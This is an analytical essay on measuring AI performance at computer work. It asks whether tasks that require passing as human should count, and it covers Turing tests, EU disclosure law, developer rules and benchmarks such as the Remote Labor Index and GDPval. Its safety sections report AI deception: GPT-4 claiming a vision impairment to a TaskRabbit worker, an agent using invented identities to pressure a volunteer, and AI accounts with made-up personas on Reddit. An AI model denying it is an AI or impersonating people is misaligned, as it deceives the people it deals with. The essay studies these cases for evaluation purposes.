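An AI that made the call in Modrák's place would have to repeat his lie about being in the office and use synthetic copies of his face and voice. It would be claiming to be human even if it never said so. If Modrák set up the call, the AI would have his authority, so this wouldn't be impersonation in the sense used here. It would still deceive his boss, who hasn't authorised anything.

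The call is also a strange way to compare AI with people. Only Modrák can make it without faking an identity. A colleague would have to fake one too, however good she was at her job, so the AI lacks something that every other worker also lacks. We learn as little from the call about how AI compares with workers in general as we do from the task of typing the US President's present location.

### An email from the user's own mailbox

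Scheduling the meeting could mislead people too, although it looks harmless by comparison and, according to the reply on Manifold, should count. If the agent writes from Modrák's own mailbox, A, B and C will probably assume that he wrote the message. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical "virtual chief of staff" that answers email as its user would, "with recipients none the wiser". The paper distinguishes personalised agents, which are tools that act for a user, from personal agents, which replicate the user's voice and reasoning. Arranging a meeting requires only a personalised agent, but the recipients may not be able to tell which kind wrote to them.

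| | Email from Modrák's mailbox | Video call as Modrák |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not saying it is an AI | Yes, unless it adds a notice | Yes |
| Being mistaken for a human | Probably | Only if the face and voice convince the boss |
| Claiming to be human | Only if it answers as him when someone asks | Yes |
| Impersonating him | No, he gave it authority | Only if he didn't arrange the call |
| Acting with his authority | Yes | Only if he arranged the call |

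In the compromise definition, "faking a human identity" can be read as excluding a task only if the AI can't complete it once everyone it deals with knows that it is an AI. This reading fits both of the reply's verdicts. Arranging the meeting counts, because the agent can sign as Modrák's AI assistant and still get three people to agree on a time. The video call doesn't, because the boss would know at once that Modrák wasn't there. The phrase can't have been meant to cover every case in which somebody takes an AI for a person, because the definition would then exclude the email about the meeting, and the first task would no longer count.

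If the agent discloses that it is a program, B might answer more slowly or feel freer to decline. A company could measure this by adding the disclosure to a random half of its agent's invitations and comparing the replies.

Identity can also come up in a task that doesn't require any pretence. While an agent is scheduling for Modrák, C might accept Wednesday and ask how Modrák's mother is doing. If the agent replies "Much better, thanks", it has claimed to be Modrák to be polite. It could have said it was his assistant and would pass the question on. A program that checks only the final calendar would give both replies the same score, so a test of honest scheduling has to check the messages too.

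### Tests that require pretence

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test based on pretence. In his game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the well-known figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about machines around 2000. In what researchers now treat as the standard Turing test, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

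Turing removed some human advantages by having the players communicate only in writing, because he didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions". But his game also requires the machine to hide its strengths. Its accuracy at arithmetic could give it away, so Turing suggested that it make deliberate mistakes. In his sample dialogue, a player asked to add 34957 and 70764 waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Such an error may help a machine pass as human, but it would be a serious fault in accounting work.

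The forecaster Matthew Barnett used a much stricter Turing test to define AGI in a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and human participants must all be experts on how current AI fails, and they all try to expose the machine. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

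The pass mark is lenient. Suppose there are five humans and one AI, and each judge names the participant most likely to be the machine. A judge who guessed at random would pick the AI one time in six. The AI passes if half the judges name a human, so it can pass even if judges identify it three times as often as they would by chance. The test is difficult because the judges are experts and have two hours.

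A less strict test is enough to show how far AI has come in short conversations. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform. In each game, an interrogator talked to a person and an AI on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which was human. A later experiment gave 205 new participants 15 minutes per game and used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

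The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI as the human. A share of 50% means the AI and the people it played against were equally convincing.

| AI | Five minutes | 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 38% | Not tested |
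| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | Not tested |

For the persona, Jones and Bergen instructed the models to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a poor imitation. The interrogators could, so the newer models' high scores don't just reflect careless guessing.

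The three-party game is harder for an AI than the two-party version because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person. In the two-party version, the interrogator talks to only one partner and has only a vague idea of how people write to judge it by, so an AI can do well. In a large public game of this kind, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), people identified bots correctly 60% of the time.

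*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a smaller test in Finland that tried to make imitation harder by using the Finnish language and culture. The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 of 36 games, and the model met a criterion the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 63%, so the result is weak evidence that Finnish judges do no better than chance.

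Unlike these judges, Modrák's boss could hear the AI. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, asked 397 people to listen to short recorded conversations and say whether one of the speakers was a machine. Listeners took nine speech systems for human in 7% to 31% of trials, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well but lacked natural rhythm, hesitation and emotion. The experiment ran until September 2025, so it didn't include newer voice systems that can listen and speak at the same time, and its figures are a poor guide to how a current system would do on the call.

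The boss also knows Modrák, whereas participants in most Turing tests are strangers. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and had it chat with 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. When the friends had to choose between the system and the researcher, they picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When they had to choose between the system and another friend pretending to be the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The friends' true success rate at telling the researcher from the system could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

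The rules of that game also discouraged personal questions, such as what the interrogator had given the target for a birthday. A suspicious boss could ask about last week's meeting. A system that could read Modrák's messages might know the answer, but the question would test its access to records more than its ability to converse.

### Surveys that set aside being human

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, takes the opposite approach from Turing. Since 2016, it has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells them to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member". This instruction appears in the 2016 wording, reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and in the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future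 of AI* (2024). AI Impacts also tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

The combined forecasts from the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2047. The next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, brought the date forward to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). These dates are not estimates of when courts will admit an AI juror or when customers will be as happy with a machine as with a person.

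In the same survey, the date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. A difference in how the two definitions treat jobs in which people want a human is unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts used the same instruction about human advantages in its question on occupations in earlier rounds.

The AI Impacts instruction removes aspects of a task, while the compromise definition removes the whole task. A juror, for example, listens to evidence, judges whether witnesses are believable and argues with the other jurors. If the only thing to ignore is the court's requirement that jurors be human, a researcher can still test an AI on all of this in a mock trial. For Modrák's call, the researcher would similarly ignore the boss's wish to see him and test whether the AI can give an accurate progress report.

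Excluding only the aspect of a task that requires a human is usually better than excluding the whole task, because it keeps more of the work. Suppose a salesperson makes 40 calls a week and one customer insists on dealing with a human. On a loose reading of the compromise definition, someone could exclude "making sales calls" because it sometimes requires a human. Under the AI Impacts instruction, the quality of the pitch, the accuracy of the quote and the follow-up email would all still count.

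The word "intrinsically" is hard to apply. The jury example depends on a legal rule, which a parliament could change. A patient's wish for a human therapist might be permanent, or it might fade after a few good conversations with an AI. The survey gives one example and leaves respondents to decide what else to ignore, so two researchers with the same expectations about AI could give different dates.

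Producing work as good as a person's is different from passing as a person. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) includes providing phone banking as well as human operators do, without annoying customers more. It also includes making a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's, and a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. Listeners can know in advance that some of the recordings are synthetic, so the test can measure the quality of the recordings without requiring anyone to believe that a person made them.

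### The argument for exclusion

The reply on Manifold gave no reason for its exception, but the most likely argument goes like this:

- A test should measure skill at the work.
- Being human is not a skill.
- An AI can pass the task only by deceiving someone about whether it is human.
- So the task should not count.

The argument has a gap even if all three premises are true. Deceiving people may itself take skill, and in Modrák's call, the deception is the task. To reach the conclusion, we also have to assume that the claim isn't about this sort of skill. Most people who say that AI matches office workers would probably accept that, but typical workers can lie to their bosses, and Ngo's forecast covers any computer task that a typical worker can do.

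A test should measure skill at the work, though an employer could object that it pays for results, however much skill they take. This objection matters most for work whose customers want a human. Ngo's own list of cognitive tasks includes therapy, and some people who see a therapist online are paying partly for another person's attention. An AI might give equally good advice but not that attention, and the loss has to count against any claim that AI can replace therapists.

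The objection doesn't justify rewarding an AI for pretending to be human. A client who believes the AI is a human therapist still hasn't had a human's attention, and the AI has hidden that. In a fair test, researchers would tell clients whether they were talking to an AI or a human, then compare how the clients did and whether they came back. Some would leave because they wanted a person, which would lower the AI's score as a replacement for therapists without showing that its advice was bad.

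Seeming human might be a skill, unlike being human. To convince a stranger, an AI has to guess what the stranger expects of people, stay consistent and answer questions designed to expose it. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. A receptionist's job may consist largely of short conversations, so a machine that people can't tell from a receptionist has presumably done at least part of the job.

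Jones and Bergen's results show that passing as a human is only loosely connected to doing the work. GPT-4o without a persona scored no better than ELIZA, although it had completed about 61% of the shop tasks in τ-bench and ELIZA has no means of looking up an order. An instruction about slang and shyness doubled GPT-4.5's score but wouldn't have made it better at customer service. With that instruction, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of the five-minute games.

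The interrogators' methods explain some of this. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. One of the interrogators' most accurate reasons for choosing a witness was that the witness didn't know something an AI would know. To pass, an AI therefore has to feign ignorance, much as Turing's machine has to get its sums wrong, even though people in most office jobs would prefer it to give the right answer.

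Convincing pretence is still evidence of some abilities, which researchers can test openly. For example, an AI could play an angry customer so that new sales staff can practise. The trainees would know it was an AI, and their instructor could judge whether it behaved as a real customer might. This computer task requires acting, but it would count even under the compromise definition because the AI doesn't deceive anyone.

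Whether an AI must deceive someone to pass a task often depends on the other person, not on the task. An AI can sell to a customer who hangs up on every AI only by hiding what it is, but it can be open with a customer who doesn't care. If tasks that require deception were excluded, the same sales call would count as a computer task or not as customers changed their minds, even though the AI stayed the same. Worse, anyone who wanted to exaggerate how well AI replaces salespeople could exclude exactly the calls on which customers reject it.

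A useful test is whether disclosing that the worker is an AI makes the task impossible or only less likely to succeed. Suppose an AI sells to 30 of every 100 customers who think it is human and to 20 of every 100 who know it isn't. The task can be done openly, so it should count, and the AI's score is 20. Modrák's call could not succeed after disclosure, however skilled the AI, because the boss has to believe that Modrák is there. On this reading, the compromise definition excludes far fewer tasks than it first seems to.

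The compromise definition still excludes some legitimate jobs. Shops hire mystery shoppers to pose as ordinary customers and report on the service. A mystery shopper who uses a shop's online chat is doing a computer task, and the shop's owner knows about the deception and has paid for it. An AI might do this very well, but the job is excluded because the AI would have to let the staff think it was a human customer, even though deceit is part of the job for a person too. This exclusion could make AI look less capable, because a task it might have passed would not count towards a claim about most computer tasks.

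The premise is also false when everyone has agreed to a game. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, so passing as human didn't wrong anyone. A researcher could test a version of the video call this way, with managers who had agreed to take some calls from their real employees and some from imitations. This would show whether AI can imitate the employees, but it wouldn't establish that AI can do Modrák's work.

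### What the law allows

The law limits running such a test on people who haven't agreed to it, at least in some places. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) says that the Digital Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the Act in July, deferred only certain duties under this article. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, providers whose systems were generating synthetic content before August have until 2 December 2026 to meet the rules on that content.

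The duty to disclose applies to systems built to interact directly with people, such as chatbots, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?*. Houthoff's *AI Act* also lists avatars and says the duty applies whether or not the system counts as high-risk. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small companies, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

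The article seems intended to cover an AI that speaks to the boss through a copy of Modrák's face, and it has a separate duty concerning deepfakes. Whether it covers an email agent is less clear. The maker might say that it built the agent to interact with Modrák, who knows it is an AI, and that the emails to A, B and C are only the agent's output, though the colleagues would probably disagree.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot aren't liable. An agent that invited staff to a meeting without disclosing that it was a bot wouldn't break this law, since it wouldn't be selling anything or seeking a vote.

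The same task can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another, and a task that was lawful in July 2026 may have been unlawful in August. Laws are a good reason not to run a test, but the definition of computer work should not depend on them. If it excluded unlawful tasks, banning a task that an AI did badly could bring the AI closer to matching human workers without any improvement in the AI.

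### Developers' rules

AI companies also impose limits. OpenAI's usage policies of March 2023 required automated systems, including chatbots, to tell users that they were interacting with an AI. Products that simulated another person, other than a historical public figure, needed that person's explicit consent or a clear label. Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden customers to use its models to convince people that they are communicating with a human when they aren't. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic also says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

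The word "sincerely" allows for games and fiction, where a user has asked the model to play a human character. If Modrák's boss asked, he would be asking sincerely, so a model that follows the rule would have to reveal that it is an AI, however good its imitation was.

Such rules can distort a Turing test. Jones and Bergen observe that a language model without instructions would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it is an AI. In the speech test, the systems often mentioned that they were assistants, so Li and colleagues instructed them not to and removed the recordings in which they still did. The published scores therefore cover only conversations in which the system did not reveal that it was an assistant. That is sensible for measuring how human a system can sound, but a test of whether it would complete Modrák's call also has to count the conversations in which it reveals that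 it is an AI.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who did not know they were taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some accounts used invented personal histories, including one that claimed to be a rape victim and another that claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated comments.

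The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers decided not to publish after users protested strongly and Reddit threatened legal action. In their instructions to the models, the researchers had falsely claimed that the users had consented.

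The researchers argued that the experiment wouldn't have worked if people had known about it. This is a fair point about method, because someone who suspects a bot may argue differently. But it meant deceiving users who had come to discuss their opinions with other people. Some users had answered an invented account of sexual violence in good faith.

OpenAI used a less realistic test that didn't involve posting anything. It took existing posts from the same forum, had its models write replies and asked human raters to compare these with users' replies. Invented biographies would have helped the models pass as human more than they helped with the task itself. Raters may not respond like people whose own opinions are being challenged, so the test can't establish how often an AI changes minds on the live forum. But it does measure the quality of the arguments, which is closer to the skill that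 matters when comparing AI with human workers.

### Measuring deception for safety

Researchers who test AI for dangerous behaviour have good reason to study the tasks that the compromise definition leaves out, because an AI that can pass as a human could defraud people or talk an employee into revealing a password. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones described the Turing test as "a game about lying for the models" and said one implication was that models seem to be really good at it.

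An early example comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was checking whether the model could gather resources and act on its own. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. In its reasoning, which the testers could read, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

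GPT-4 claimed to be human in that exchange, but it didn't impersonate a particular person. It also relied on a researcher, who operated the browser by following its commands. One conversation can't show how often the model would lie, and GPT-4 is long out of date. But the exchange does show why an evaluator might want to know whether a model will deceive someone when a task gets difficult. In AISI's July 2026 tests, an agent did something similar on a larger scale, using invented identities to pressure a software volunteer.

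Evaluators have to separate whether a model can pass as human when told to from whether it will do so unprompted. Jones and Bergen measured the first, with people who had agreed to take part. A model could do very well on the Turing test and still tell the truth whenever it mattered, or it could lie constantly but badly. To study unprompted lying, an evaluator can give an agent an ordinary errand, such as arranging the meeting, and have a consenting participant ask partway through whether it is human.

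Scores from such a test shouldn't go into a total of computer tasks completed, because success means opposite things in the two settings. If the agent tells Modrák's boss that it is an AI, someone applying the broad definition must record a failure, while a safety evaluator would consider it a good result.

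## What leaving tasks out does to a claim about human workers

When someone says that AI succeeds at 90% of office work, the figure comes from the tasks that researchers tested, and the claim usually covers more than those. Let e be the excluded share, the fraction of the work in the claim that the test leaves out, and let s be the AI's success rate on the rest. Its success rate on all the work is then

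s(1 − e) + xe,

where x is its success rate on the excluded work. Without evidence about x, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so the AI's success on all the work lies between s(1 − e) and s(1 − e) + e. With s = 0.9 and e = 0.4, that is anywhere from 54% to 94%.

A better model raises both ends of the range by the same amount, so the distance between them is always e. If 40% of the work is excluded, an AI with a perfect score on the rest may still succeed at only 60% of the whole.

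Solving for x can be more useful than giving the range. For the AI to succeed at a share c of all the work, x has to be at least (c − s(1 − e))/e. In this example, for AI to do 80% of the work, it would have to succeed on at least (0.80 − 0.54)/0.4, or 65%, of what the test left out. An accountant may not know x for her own job but still be able to say whether 65% is believable.

The share of work left out depends on both the test and the claim. Epoch AI cites estimates that tasks people can do remotely make up roughly 35% of tasks in the US economy. A test that covered all of them would leave out none of the tasks relevant to a claim about remote work, but about 65% of those relevant to a claim about all US work. People who make these claims also need to say whether they are counting tasks, hours or wages, because the same exclusion can be small by one measure and large by another.

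### An invented job of 100 tasks

Suppose a job consists of 100 equally important tasks. The rates below are invented, and each row adds one group to those above it.

| Group added | Tasks | AI's success on the group | AI's score so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confined to the computer | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Needs outside data | 15 | 70% | 86% |
| Needs correspondence | 20 | 40% | 76% |
| Needs a human identity | 5 | 0% | 72.5% |

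The third score, for example, is (54 + 10.5 + 8)/95. The narrow definition includes only the first group, so the AI scores 90%. The same AI scores 76% under the compromise definition and 72.5% under the broad one.

Most of the fall comes from the correspondence tasks. The human-identity tasks account for less than four points of it because there are only five of them. Modrák's video call made these tasks the centre of the argument on Manifold. They would matter far more to Ngo's forecast, because a single failure can make it false.

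The AI's score on the whole job also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If each correspondence task takes three times as long as any other task, weighting tasks by hours lowers the score from 72.5% to about 63%.

Comparing the AI with people also requires human scores. Suppose a human worker succeeds on 95% of the first group, 90% of the second, 70% of the third and all of the fourth. The 70% is low because colleagues ignore her emails too. She is 5 points ahead of the AI on the narrow definition, about 13 on the compromise and 17 on the broad one. Leaving tasks out makes the AI look closer to her here because it removes the work on which her lead is largest. That isn't necessarily the work on which the AI scores lowest. If the AI and humans alike got only 40% of colleagues to answer, including correspondence would lower the AI's score but also shrink the human's lead.

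### What the Remote Labor Index leaves out

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents can complete whole projects of the kind clients pay freelancers to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. They judged 43 categories eligible. (The appendix gives 45, and its list of 18 exclusions would leave 46.) They then bought 550 samples of past work from freelancers. The final set has 240 projects from 23 categories. About half of the 41 missing categories met the eligibility criteria.

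The reasons for excluding work were very mixed.

| Excluded work | Example | Can a person do it at the computer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical work | Local photography | No |
| Work with the client | Tutoring | Yes |
| Work in a team | Project management | Yes |
| Testing the client's live services | Looking for faults in a website | Yes |
| Collecting data from sites that forbid bots | | Yes |
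| Work that takes time to judge | Improving a site's rank in search results | Yes |
| Work the marking software can't display | Desktop applications | Yes |
| Work that AI can often do already | Content writing | Yes |
| Work with sensitive personal information | Most legal work | Yes |

Every row except the first describes computer work under the broad definition. That work was awkward to include, often for the same reasons researchers seal their tests.

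Unlike most of the other exclusions, leaving out content writing lowers the score as an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded it because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would reveal little about differences between models. That makes sense in a test for tracking progress. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects, and they concluded that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond AI. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they had already removed some of the easiest work. They do warn about the opposite mistake, noting that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the work they excluded.

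Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project, but half the projects took less than 11.5 hours.

The best score has since risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update that Import AI (2026) dates to July, lists 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranks the three models in the same order.

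Some of that rise comes from the setup. At launch, each attempt could cost up to $30, and the average was $2.34. The newer agents had budgets of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising it. These changes make the comparison with 2025 less direct, but the newer setup is probably a better guide to what an employer could get. Even $150 is well below the $633 that the average project cost when a person did it.

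### What GDPval leaves out

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started from occupations rather than freelance projects. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each one, picked the "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and software developers, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

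GDPval counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighting the tasks by O*NET ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency. GPT-4o classified each task as digital or not. An occupation that only just qualified could therefore have 40% of its weighted work away from the computer. That is the same excluded share as in the 54% to 94% example, before counting anything else GDPval leaves out.

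It does leave out more. Patwardhan and colleagues list several kinds of work that are out of scope even if a person does them on a computer:

- tasks that rely on extensive tacit knowledge;
- tasks that need personally identifiable information;
- tasks that use proprietary software;
- tasks that involve communication between individuals.

Each remaining task consists of a request, often with reference files, and calls for a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Professionals in the occupation compare the AI's version with a human expert's without being told which is which. The AI gets one attempt, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, the score doesn't cover cases where the AI would have to build up context or improve its work over several drafts. In one version of the abstract, Patwardhan and colleagues call these "digital knowledge-work tasks", which describes them much better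 than the title's broader "real-world economically valuable tasks".

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's work 47.6% of the time. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts within months. OpenAI's own figures are 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These figures look very strange beside the same models' results on the RLI.

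| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Both tests exclude physical work and dealing with clients, so those exclusions can't explain much of the gap. But many RLI projects need 3D models, video or audio, while GDPval has far more research and writing. RLI projects also take people longer. Two researchers can agree on which tasks count as computer work and still get 85% and 6%, depending on which of those tasks they sample.

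A GDPval score isn't an ordinary success rate either. When a second group of experts reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic. An employer who only wants usable work would therefore score GPT-5 higher than GDPval does, and one who can't tolerate a serious mistake might score it lower.

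Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech project that AI will reach a success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030, but only on text-based tasks and by a lower standard of quality than GDPval's. If text-based tasks made up half of a job and the projection held for them, AI's success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from 44%, if it failed at everything else, to 98.5%, if it did everything else perfectly.

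### Whether the excluded work is harder

In the invented job, AI is assumed to do worse on each group of tasks that a sealed test leaves out. If that is usually true, the real answer is towards the bottom of the range.

METR's study of long software tasks provides the most direct evidence. Its researchers suspected that real work is "messier" than benchmark work, and they listed 16 factors that might make it so, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working and whether marking needs more than an automatic check. They scored each task's messiness by counting the factors that applied to it.

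The researchers then predicted AI's success rate on each task from how long the task takes people, and compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. On that estimate, a task with a messiness score of eight would have a success rate about 40 percentage points lower than an equally long task with a score of three.

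METR's tasks averaged about 3 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so a lot of professional work may be messier than anything it tested. However, the pattern is a correlation across software tasks, so the 8-point difference can't be assumed to apply to other work, such as answering a sales manager's email. METR also found that AI was improving at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness seems to have delayed success on these tasks without stopping progress.

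An experiment with GDPval supports the same conclusion. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context. The files were the same, so the extra difficulty came from having to decide what to do, which is part of most office jobs.

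But plenty of excluded work isn't harder. The clearest example is content writing, which Mazeika and colleagues removed for being too easy. Correspondence can also be easy for AI when the other person cooperates, judging by the 99.3% score with simulated telecom customers. And work confined to a computer can be hard, as the OS-Omni results on iOS show.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Fable 5's first reported RLI score was 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects. That implies 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, and if it had completed them all, 23.8%. The later score of 15.8% falls between these bounds and corresponds to 38 successes out of 240. Assuming that no earlier verdict changed, Fable 5 completed three of the 22, or about 14%, so the missing projects were roughly as hard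 as the others. This comparison doesn't cover tutoring or project management, which were never among the 240, but it shows that missing work isn't always harder.

The length of a task isn't a reliable guide to how hard it is for a model either. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Current models can produce digital art in minutes where a person would need hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Removing long projects from the RLI would probably not make it much easier.

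It is reasonable to expect AI to do worse on messy, loosely specified work and on work with real third parties, since most of the evidence supports this. But it isn't reasonable to assume the same of all work that reaches outside the computer. Finding the UN's life table, for example, is easier than many sealed tasks. A single guess at x for all the excluded work hides these differences, so it is better to estimate each group separately, as in the invented job, even if some estimates are rough.

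### Epoch AI's argument about bundles

So far, the arithmetic has treated work as separate tasks that researchers can add or remove. Epoch AI objected to this in 2025, in response to METR's finding that AI could do software tasks that take people about an hour. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, and models could already write good ones quickly, yet people still wrote their own. Epoch AI gave several reasons, including that real tasks come in bundles.

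The essay's writer went through emails he had received and asked what had stopped an AI from answering them. To reply to one about a possible job, the AI would have to know his schedule and whether he was interested in the job. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would have to know what he and the other person had said. To advise someone about working in Epoch AI's field, it would have to know what the organisation is like from the inside. Writing the email is a small part of each task, and a test of email writing provides this information in the prompt.

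A bundle can also be much harder than its parts. Suppose an errand combines one task from each of the first three groups in the invented job: finding figures, putting them in a report and getting a colleague to approve it. The AI's success rates on these tasks are 90%, 70% and 40%, an average of about 67%. If the errand fails whenever any part does, and the failures are independent, the AI completes it only about 25% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4).

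In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI tested AI on three tasks from the writer's own job. One was moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which takes him about two hours and is mostly grunt work. Claude, running in a browser, had trouble even copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but left out some footnotes and made up the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers. Any one of these steps might look trivial in a benchmark. The trial was informal, with under an hour spent on each task, and the models are now out of date, so it illustrates bundling better than it measures today's AI.

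Epoch AI attributes the problem to the need for benchmarks that researchers can run quickly and mark automatically, which favours clean tasks. This explanation doesn't quite fit GDPval, where human experts do the main marking and spend over an hour on each comparison. The RLI also relies on people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.25%. Paying people to mark the work lets researchers include products that no program can judge, but it doesn't restore the conversation that the product was based on.

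The best reply to Epoch AI is that bundles can change. Tasks are bundled as they are partly because people remember conversations and know their own preferences without extra effort, so nobody had a reason to write them down. A company could record its meetings, give an agent access to calendars and have employees list the sorts of offers they would consider. The email about the project would then be an ordinary writing task. Epoch AI accepts some of this, noting that access to a schedule is easy to fix and that automation has often required companies to reorganise how they work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found clients combining tasks in new ways in postings that involve AI, though the new bundles may not be any easier for AI.

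The RLI also offers a partial reply, because each of its projects combines several pieces of work. One project requires a floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, all consistent with each other. The best score on such projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year. But Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects whose brief and files contained everything the freelancer needed, so the RLI tests combined work without the missing context that makes Epoch AI's emails hard.

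Epoch AI is right that a score on separate tasks is weak evidence about a job as companies organise it now. The reply is right that much of the missing context is a matter of access, like Bolin's knowledge of his company's code. It would be unfair to call an AI less able than an employee because nobody told it what was said in a meeting. But an employer who wants to replace the employee still has to pay for the recordings, deal with the privacy problems and persuade staff to accept being recorded, and any claim about replacement should take this into account.

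### From separate tasks to a whole job

Even a high score on every group of tasks would leave some distance between doing the tasks and doing the job. Part of it is the cost of checking. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert would save by letting the AI try a task once, reviewing the result and redoing the work if it wasn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

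where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is how often the model's work is good enough, and H is the time the expert would take alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as the expert. With w at 0.39, though, the whole process took about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast.

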